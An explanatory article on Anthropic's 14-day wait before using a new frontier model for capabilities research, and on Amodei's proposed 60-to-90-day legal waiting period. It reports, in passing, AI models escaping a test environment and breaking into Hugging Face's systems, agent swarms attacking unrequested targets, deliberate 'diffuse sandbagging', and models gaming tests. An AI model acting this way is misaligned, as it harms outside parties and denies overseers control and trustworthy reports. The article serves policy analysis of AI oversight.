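# Anthropic's 14-day wait before using its newest model for AI development

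## How AI models came to help build their successors

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier (the highest level of capability that any company has reached), Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Such a rule would have had little point in 2023, when people still did nearly all the work of building AI models, but by 2026 the models did a large share of it.

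### From pretraining to release

A frontier model consists mostly of weights, a vast collection of numbers that a training program sets. Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, code and other data, and removes duplicates and junk. The model then predicts the next fragment of each document, and after each batch of predictions the program adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments slightly more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language, programming and the world, but it tends to continue documents rather than carry out requests.

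Later training turns the model into something people can use. Staff train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Much of the work on alignment also happens at this stage. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains alignment as both how well a model follows its users' intentions and how well it keeps to human values. During and after this training, staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do, including tasks it shouldn't do for just anyone, such as planning a cyberattack, and look for signs that it cheats or deceives.

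The company then starts to use the model itself, often before releasing it to the public or to selected customers. This stage is called internal deployment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on AI's part in the company's own work, includes a chart of engineers' output that marks separate dates for when staff got Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released. As soon as a model is deployed internally, it can work on its successor, which can work on the next model once it is ready.

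### What the models do in the laboratory

Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, running the computing clusters, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, reading the results, deciding what to try next). Claude already does a large share of the engineering. By May 2026 it had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company first offered its programming agent, Claude Code. Claude also fixes faults. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two to three days.

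Claude also runs experiments once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code.

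In another trial, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

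Anthropic says people still decide which questions matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It sees Claude improving at these decisions too, though the evidence is more limited. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and in early 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

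### Routine help and full RSI

AI that helps to build better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but writers differ on how much the AI must do for the term to apply. In its June report, Anthropic kept the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully on its own. Amodei applies it to any use of AI models to improve the next generation, which he describes as "a broad spectrum of activities" in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The mild end includes things AI companies have done for years, such as having models write code for filtering data or make the chips' arithmetic more efficient. The far end, which he calls "full RSI", is a model building its successor, which builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. In his view, AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in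 the near future, and he thinks any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

The definition of RSI affects policy. If the term means only the extreme case, a law can simply forbid it, and no company would yet be breaking that law. But if RSI is a range and every AI company is already somewhere on it, someone has to set a limit within that range. Amodei proposes doing this with the waiting period.

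Most of the danger lies close to full recursive self-improvement (RSI). In June, Anthropic thought the most likely future was one in which AI does most of the development work, people still set directions and judge results, and human review limits the pace. The company had already found that people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. Under full RSI, human review would no longer limit the pace, and progress would depend on available computing power and how quickly the models find more efficient methods. Small faults could also build up. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic concedes that such behaviour might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation that models build, until people lose control of them.

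### The open letter

By the summer of 2026, many of the people doing this work wanted a way to slow it down. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later recorded 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. A tally in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* put the signatories at nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google's.

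The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

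Concern had grown shortly before the letter appeared, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Next Web reported that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the letter by saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." Anthropic had addressed this objection in June, writing that one laboratory can pause immediately, but that the main effect is to change who leads the race. That argument has some force against a full stop, but less against small steps that a company can take without falling behind. By the autumn, Anthropic had begun to take some of these steps.

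### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter had, writing that companies must immediately slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

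He also explained why he saw little point in the slowdown that others proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Current models show the important faults, and he thought "even an extra year or two" of work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

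His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, without waiting for its rivals.

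The September plan did not specify which uses of a new model a company should give up, or for how long. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had already suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only some months after its training ended, perhaps nine. They work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy.

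Amodei took up a much shorter version of the idea in his second essay, on 30 November. By then, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a careful company near the front can raise its rivals' standards, because recruits and customers reward good practice, but he admits that leading in this way also speeds up the whole field.

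Critics of this position think Amodei has misjudged how much time safety needs. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who does not know where the edge is and should stop the car, not just slow down. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume, slowly, only if the talks failed. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. Amodei expects a great deal from one or two years. Both figures are judgements, and much of the disagreement over whether to slow down or stop comes from the difference between them.

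The second essay sets out five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them, and Lifland quotes much of the wording:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
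3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. For a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not improved to match.

Alongside the proposals, Amodei listed measures Anthropic was taking voluntarily. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. It has delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. It keeps its most sensitive models on restricted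 computing clusters, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He also listed the 14-day wait, which he calls an experiment and a small first step towards the fourth principle.

These measures apply at different stages of a model's development. The pause in releases keeps new models from the public, but Anthropic's researchers can keep using them. The training delay postpones a model that does not exist yet. Only the 14-day wait limits what research Anthropic may use an already trained frontier model for.

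## What the 14-day rule forbids, allows and leaves undefined

Amodei introduced the wait as an experiment in a two-sentence statement, which Häggström quotes in full. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

### The terms

The rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If Anthropic trains a small, cheap model for routine customer work, it can therefore use that model for capabilities research (work meant to make future models more able) on the day the model is ready. It can also use any model for this research once that model's 14 days have passed.

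The wording leaves unclear whether Amodei means the highest level that any company has reached or the highest that Anthropic has reached. A new Claude that beats every earlier Claude but trails a rival's best model would have to wait only under the second reading. That reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a new model speeds up Anthropic's research only to the extent that it improves on the one its researchers already have. It is also easier to apply, since Anthropic cannot test a model that a rival keeps in-house.

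The 14 days run from the end of training, whether or not anyone would have used the model in that time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. If such a delay lasts longer than two weeks, the 14-day wait ends before most researchers have the model, so it does not slow AI development.

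The rule bars Anthropic from applying the new model, which most naturally means using it to do work. On that reading, researchers may still study the model, measure where a new training method helped, and plan the next model accordingly, as long as people or older models do the work.

Safety and security work is exempt, according to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Parekh describes the rule the same way. Besides being tested, the new model can do safety and security work itself, for instance by running an alignment experiment or searching the company's systems for weaknesses. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own models did much of the searching that turned up its 18,000 security issues, so the exemption allows a good deal of useful work to continue. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of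 Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong on 11 November, before Amodei's announcement, proposed a stricter wait during which a company could use a new model internally only for safety testing.

It also means that the newest and least familiar model can start work inside the company at once, in areas where a hidden fault could do serious damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers this kind of danger, including "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. Anthropic concluded that its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from the forms of misalignment it examined, but it was assessing models it already had, and staff know much less about a model that has just finished training.

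Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) adds the condition that the exempt work may continue only if Anthropic considers the model safe for internal use. Radar Digital, a news site, gives no source for this, and the condition appears neither in Parekh's summary nor in the sentences Häggström quotes. It is plausible, because Anthropic's August report has a section on a review before internal deployment, so the company already had a similar check. But Radar Digital may have been describing that check rather than a term of the new rule. If the condition is part of the rule, alignment researchers must also wait until somebody clears the model, and the exemption may not start on the first day.

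The 14-day rule is a public promise by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but it is not yet part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, so breaking the rule would not breach that policy. On a page updated two days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic (2026) still lists version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July, as the newest. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, though Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes "to formalize" them over time. He also says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

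Radar Digital reports that Anthropic intends to publish updates on the results. The two sentences set no measure of success, so it is unclear what result would lead the company to lengthen or drop the wait. Lifland sees some value in simply practising the technique. That seems right, since Anthropic would learn how often staff ask for exceptions and which tasks they cannot classify, even if the wait is too short to slow research much.

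### An invented calendar

In this invented example, Anthropic finishes training a model called New early on 1 March, which counts as day 1. New is clearly more capable than any other model the company has. Staff have been using a model called Old, which finished training in December and has already completed its own wait.

On day 1, New may not design, run or assess experiments meant to make later models more capable. Old does that work, as it did in February. Gould and Bostock (2026) emphasize in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues during a waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Meanwhile, Anthropic's alignment staff can test New and use it in their own research, and the security team can use it to look for vulnerabilities in the company's systems. If Radar Digital is right, somebody must first judge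 New safe for internal use.

On day 7, staff know more about New than they did on 1 March, but the permissions are the same. The rule has no stages, so the wait is 14 days whether the first week is clean or alarming.

On 15 March (day 15), New may join capabilities research. The rule's wording does not require it to have passed any test. In annawang's list of design choices, a wait can last for a fixed time or until the developer meets some condition, and Anthropic chose a fixed time. If testers discovered on 13 March that New cheats on long tasks, the 14-day rule would still let it start work on its successor two days later. Somebody would have to stop it under another rule or make a separate decision to stop it.

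Now suppose a still more capable model, Newer, finishes training on 10 March. Its own 14-day wait runs to the end of 23 March. From 15 March, New can do the research that Newer is still barred from doing. When models arrive this quickly, the researchers can always use one that is only a few weeks old.

### When training ends

The rule's schedule depends on a clear date for the end of training, and there may not be one. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and staff can use an early checkpoint while training continues. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a chart of Anthropic's public models and internal snapshots, made by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of the snapshots is an early version of Mythos Preview from late February. METR dated each internal snapshot by when most Anthropic employees could use it.

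Taken literally, a ban on using the model in the first 14 days "after training" does not cover its use during training. Anthropic could use an early checkpoint for capabilities research for weeks while still improving the model. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, and Anthropic is very unlikely to intend it, but the wording does not rule it out.

Other start dates also have problems. If the clock starts when pretraining ends, the later stages of training may take up the 14 days, and Anthropic can then use the finished model for AI development immediately. If every update restarts the clock, Anthropic can never use a model for this work if it updates that model every ten days.

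Under annawang's preferred solution, each checkpoint would have its own waiting period. The wait would start when the company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights. The company could keep training the model in the meantime, because further training of the same weights would not count as using it. A stricter version would also block further training, but annawang gives two reasons against it. Companies would set aside fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would delay their work. Better methods would also accumulate unused while training was paused, then produce a larger jump once it resumed.

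Anthropic's wording also leaves unclear whether a new model may be trained further during the 14 days. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and the improved version is arguably a "future AI model". A strict reader could conclude that Anthropic must not train a new model any further for two weeks. The milder reading, that a model may keep learning but may not work on its successor, fits Amodei's stated aim better.

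### Which upgrades count

Taken literally, even a slight improvement advances the frontier. In practice, Anthropic needs a measure of capability and a minimum improvement that triggers the wait, because a new version may be better at programming and slightly worse at something else. Amodei's proposal for the law applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but Anthropic's own rule omits "significantly". The company may intend to wait after smaller improvements too, or Amodei may only have worded the rule more casually.

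Whether a new model triggers the wait depends on both the minimum step and which older model Anthropic compares it with. If the minimum step is 5 points on a capability index and each upgrade adds 2, a company that compares each upgrade with the one before never has to wait, however capable its models become. annawang's proposal avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so the third upgrade, which is 6 points higher, triggers a wait. The proposal also penalizes companies that wrongly claim a model is exempt, and it excludes models below a minimum level of capability.

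The choice between public and internal models matters just as much. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September, Anthropic's best internal model averaged about 5 points higher than its best public one on the index in METR's chart. A model can therefore outperform everything Anthropic sells and still be unremarkable to its researchers.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define such a wait in two ways. A company must use models that are at least a certain age, or it must use models no more capable than those it had trained by a certain date. Under the second definition, a new model that merely matches an old one at lower cost can start work immediately. Anthropic's rule mixes the two, since a model's capability decides whether it has to wait and its age decides when the wait is over.

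Small upgrades could be the rule's first test. Pretraining of the next generation has been put off, so any model that advances the frontier in the meantime will probably be an improved version of an existing one. When Lifland estimated the effect of the legally required wait that Amodei wants, he assumed it would apply to every incremental improvement, and he called that assumption generous. Anthropic hasn't published a threshold for its own rule, so that rule may not cover every incremental improvement either.

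### Which tasks count as research

The rule's effect may depend most on what "research" means. Building a model also takes a great deal of engineering, which is where Claude already contributes most. If "research" covers only choosing and interpreting experiments, a new model could write most of its successor's training code during the wait, and the rule would do very little. The wait can limit the speed of AI development only if "research" covers all work on future models' capabilities.

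It is unclear whether the rule covers generating training data. A new model can write thousands of practice problems with worked solutions, and Anthropic can train the next model on them. The purpose is to improve a future model, but the work could be called production rather than research. The same doubt applies to writing code to filter data, which Amodei places at the mild end of RSI. If the rule is read broadly, the new model can't do even this routine work for two weeks, while an older model can do all of it. The wait depends on a model's age and capability, regardless of how risky the task is.

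The phrase "future AI models" also helps to close a loophole, because it is not limited to frontier models. A company can train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, so that the small model picks up some of the large one's skill. Using New to train a smaller copy this way during the wait appears to break the rule, because the copy is a future AI model too. If the rule allowed it, Anthropic could distil New on day 2 and use the copy for capabilities research, since the copy would not itself advance the frontier.

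Grading is easier to classify. The newest model is taking part in capabilities research if it reads the results of ten training experiments and picks the most promising method, or if it scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning to make that model more capable. Grading a test for deception, however, falls under the safety exemption.

The rule is harder to apply to general software tools. If the new model repairs the program that shares out computing time among Anthropic's teams, the repair helps the safety researchers but also speeds up the next training run. Under the words "aimed at", the repair's purpose decides whether it is allowed, and two engineers could honestly describe that purpose differently. Judging by effects would be stricter, but almost any improvement to shared software speeds up capabilities research a little, so the new model could hardly work on the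 company's code at all. In most of these cases the staff can give the job to the older model, which is a small inconvenience for two weeks but would be a larger one over 90 days.

### Work that serves safety and capability

McCandlish clarified that the new model may do safety work, but much safety work also makes models more capable. In the trial described earlier, a team of Claude agents looked for ways a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. That is a safety problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A good solution would also help developers build stronger models by giving them better training signals for tasks that people find hard to grade. Work on stopping models from cheating also improves both safety and capability, since a coding assistant that fixes the bug is safer and more useful than one that games the test.

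The rule's wording does not specify whether to judge such a project by its main purpose, its likely effects or the team that runs it. Judging by purpose is simple, but it gives anyone who wants the best available model a reason to call a project safety work. Judging by effects would forbid some of the research that the exemption exists to protect. As a compromise, Anthropic could let the safety team use New at once but keep the results from the people building the next model until day 15, though nothing in the two sentences requires this.

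The exemption is broad enough that Anthropic could treat its response to an emergency, such as a harmful model that is already causing damage, as security work and use its new model from the first day. annawang's stricter proposal needs an emergency clause, under which an auditor can release a single checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

### Release during the wait

The rule restricts how Anthropic uses a new model in its own research, and its wording doesn't stop the company from selling access to the model on day 1. Anthropic has paused general releases for now, and Constantin reports that the pause has delayed some launches. Anthropic could release a model during the 14 days without breaking the rule once the pause ends, or before then if it offers the model only to selected customers.

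Under the rule, customers, possibly including other AI developers, could use the new model for capabilities research while Anthropic's own researchers had to use the old one. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish between a lag that applies only inside the company, as Anthropic's does, and a "uniform" lag that also applies to outside use.

Some writers would require public release before a company uses a model for AI development. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a law that would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. He expects the experience gained to help with alignment. Brinton would likewise restrict AI companies to publicly released models for their internal research and development, partly because outsiders could then see what the systems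 can do. Under either rule, if Anthropic held back a model because its misuse classifiers were not ready, it could not use that model to build a successor, however long ago training had ended. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic can keep such a model from the public for months and still use it for capabilities research from day 15.

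## The 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants in law

Anthropic made the 14-day rule for itself and can drop it at any time. Amodei also wants a federal law that would make every frontier company wait longer. In the wording Lifland quotes, the wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could "increase it substantially". During the wait, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. As far as Parekh can tell, no head of a frontier AI company had proposed such a limit before.

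Gould and Bostock report that Amodei likens the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. In AI development, the chain reaction is each model helping to build a better one. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would limit that chain to six generations a year. A 90-day wait would limit it to four, and a 14-day wait to 26.

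The wait slows this chain but does not require a person to take part in it. After 60 days, the law as quoted would permit even the "full RSI" that Amodei considers dangerous. Other parts of his plan would have to prevent that, such as the government's power to block a training run. Some of Anthropic's critics want a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters called for one outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

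### How the law would differ from Anthropic's rule

In the table, "unclear" marks a term that neither Amodei's quoted wording nor the reports about it settle.

| | Anthropic's own rule | The law Amodei proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Trigger | A model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" |
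| Who has to wait | Anthropic | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Who can change the length | Anthropic | A qualified agency can lengthen it; unclear whether it can shorten it |
| What follows a breach | Unclear; the rule is not part of Anthropic's safety policy | Unclear |
| Exemptions | Safety and security work | Unclear, but the ban covers only work that improves future frontier models |

In the invented calendar used earlier, a model called New finishes training on 1 March and can join capabilities research on 15 March. Under the law it could join on 30 April after a 60-day wait, or on 30 May after 90 days.

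The trigger needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline could decide which companies the law slows. Suppose the law compares each new model with the best model that any company has. Anthropic trains one well above that level on 1 March and has to wait until 30 April. A rival reaches the same level on 1 April. Because its model is no better than Anthropic's, the rival can use it to develop a successor that day, 29 days before Anthropic can do the same. Such a law would favour the second company over the first. If the law instead compares each model with the same company's earlier ones, both companies wait 60 days.

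The two texts also differ in what they forbid. Anthropic's rule covers "research aimed at" more capable models, so it depends on purpose and may leave out engineering. The proposed law covers any use that enhances a future frontier model, which would seem to include writing training code and generating training data. But it is looser in another respect, because it covers only future *frontier* models. A company could distil its new model into a small, cheap one below the frontier, then immediately use that copy to develop the next frontier model. A court might treat that as an indirect use of the new model, but a well-drafted bill would settle the point. Amodei was sketching principles, and legislators may word the law differently.

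The agency's discretion to change the wait may matter more than its initial length. If AI progress speeds up, companies can achieve more in 60 days, and an agency can lengthen the wait faster than Congress can amend a law. Amodei's sentence sets no upper limit on the wait and gives no criteria for changing it.

Amodei has since explained why he distrusts open-ended powers of this kind. In a long post on X, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he discussed whether a government body should be able to block a model's release at will or only through a uniform procedure, for instance in court. He argued that agencies with unlimited power often feel no pressure to be rigorous and can end up more lenient, while agencies that must justify their decisions tend to be stricter. He admitted this looks at first like a company protecting its interests. If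 he is right, the power to lengthen the wait also needs a procedure, or the agency may never use it.

Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. A fixed wait partly avoids this problem, because to apply the first 60 or 90 days an agency only has to decide whether a model is significantly more capable, which is easier than deciding whether it is safe. The agency still has to judge safety when it considers extending the wait from 90 days to 180.

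The law would also be a minimum. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further "in most areas", and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports that passage. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. So a company that waited the full 90 days and then lost control of its model could still be sued. Amodei's sentence on the wait includes no penalty for ending it early.

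### Why Anthropic does not wait 60 days alone

Amodei's case for moving cautiously on his own rests on competition. Constantin quotes him calling the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". According to Parekh, he also wrote that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

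If Anthropic is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and only Anthropic waits, a 14-day wait still lets its researchers use the new model for about six and a half weeks before the rival has an equally good one. With a 60-day wait, both companies would start using models of that level at the same time. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic's researchers would spend a month working with a weaker model than the rival's. The wait also recurs with every new frontier model, unlike the delay to pretraining. That may be why Amodei accepted a six-week delay to pretraining but only a two-week wait before using new models.

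The Straits Times, in a Reuters report, interprets the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants as a sign of investor pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic can still release a model during the wait, so the wait could hurt sales only by slowing work on the next one.

The share price is weak evidence of whether investors minded the wait. Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher on 30 November, according to Nolan, and Reuters had them up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading. But the company had gone public only that month, and its share price was volatile. The previous week it had dipped below the $83 IPO price. A rise of 8% to $98.85 implies a previous close of about $91.50, so the shares had already gained more than 10% from their low before the essay appeared. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using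 AI to defeat encryption. And the essay announced several measures, so even a rise caused entirely by the essay would not show what investors thought of the wait.

Häggström objects that Amodei wants the longer waits but will not adopt them without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so.

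This principle is hard to dispute if Anthropic's own models are the likely cause of a disaster. It is less decisive if a rival would build the same thing two months later. A delay at Anthropic would then give the world little extra time, and the company might lose the influence that Amodei relies on heavily to raise rivals' standards.

But he concedes in a footnote that this "still works to some extent" for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz uses this to argue that a company can raise standards from second place or a tie for first. He also considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks raising rivals to that level does little to make up for speeding up the whole field. The concession weakens the case against Anthropic waiting 60 days on its own, because by Amodei's account it could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

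Häggström's position is part of a wider debate about SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander opposed the idea in the essay "Against SURA", and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote replies in its favour. Raising awareness is a possible answer to the worry that a lone stop merely changes who leads the race. If a leading company shut down its research and explained why, voters and politicians might make the others stop too. A 60-day wait would be a much weaker signal, but the company would give up much less, and legislators would have a working example of the law Amodei wants them to pass.

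Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warns against unilateral American delays.

### Whether the United States can afford the wait

That warning is in tension with his own proposal, since a federal waiting period would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. The two positions are compatible only if the American lead is long enough that a short delay wouldn't erase it. With a lead of six months, an American company that waited 90 days would still be using a model about three months ahead of the best Chinese one. But Amodei's range for the lead is closer to a maximum than an average, so the margin could be smaller.

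According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asks Congress for three export-control measures, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, supports this position with figures. It takes the safety case for slowing down as given and considers only national security. Parrack argues that the main American advantage is compute, since the United States has about nine times as much as China. Parrack puts that lead at several years and the lead in research at a few months.

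More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research speed increases less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The second number is close to the square root of the first, so four times the compute would give roughly twice the speed. An American company that lost its lead in capability could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and spend the rest on safety and security.

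The United States would also have far more compute left for using AI in the economy and the armed forces. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and spends half of it on research. If the United States spends the same amount out of its 9 units, it has 8.5 left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. American companies compete with one another, so each may want to spend half a unit on research. If four of them do, the United States has 7 units left, which is still 14 times as much as China.

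China pooling its compute would weaken the argument more, and Parrack lists this among the main objections. If five American companies shared the 9 units equally while China put everything into one project, each American company would have 1.8 times the Chinese project's compute. By the square-root rule, the American company's research would go only about 1.3 times as fast. Parrack also considers the possibility that export controls fail, which would shrink the nine-to-one advantage itself.

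Theft is another danger. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or copy the methods behind it, and sees a slower pace as a chance to improve security. A waiting period makes that security more urgent because thieves would not follow it. Someone who copied New's weights on 2 March could use them for capabilities research immediately, while Anthropic had to wait almost two more months.

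Parrack also suggests that a slower pace may not delay development overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. More careful development might avoid such setbacks. This argument supports better security or monitoring more than it supports a waiting period, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a ban on capabilities research would not have prevented that test.

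Parrack's main example of a slower pace is a cap on the compute that companies use for research, so the figures do not directly measure the effect of a waiting period. Lifland does estimate that effect. He expects a 60-to-90-day wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, so a country with a six-month lead would still be ahead. He nevertheless considers the American lead far too short because he thinks safety needs many years. The United States could probably adopt the wait Amodei proposes without losing its lead, but it could not make the wait much longer without an agreement with China.

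### How rival companies responded

In September, other companies had welcomed the general idea of slowing down. Parekh recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with Amodei's first essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, disagreed.

On 30 November, the day of the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles behind the plan. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards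 before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

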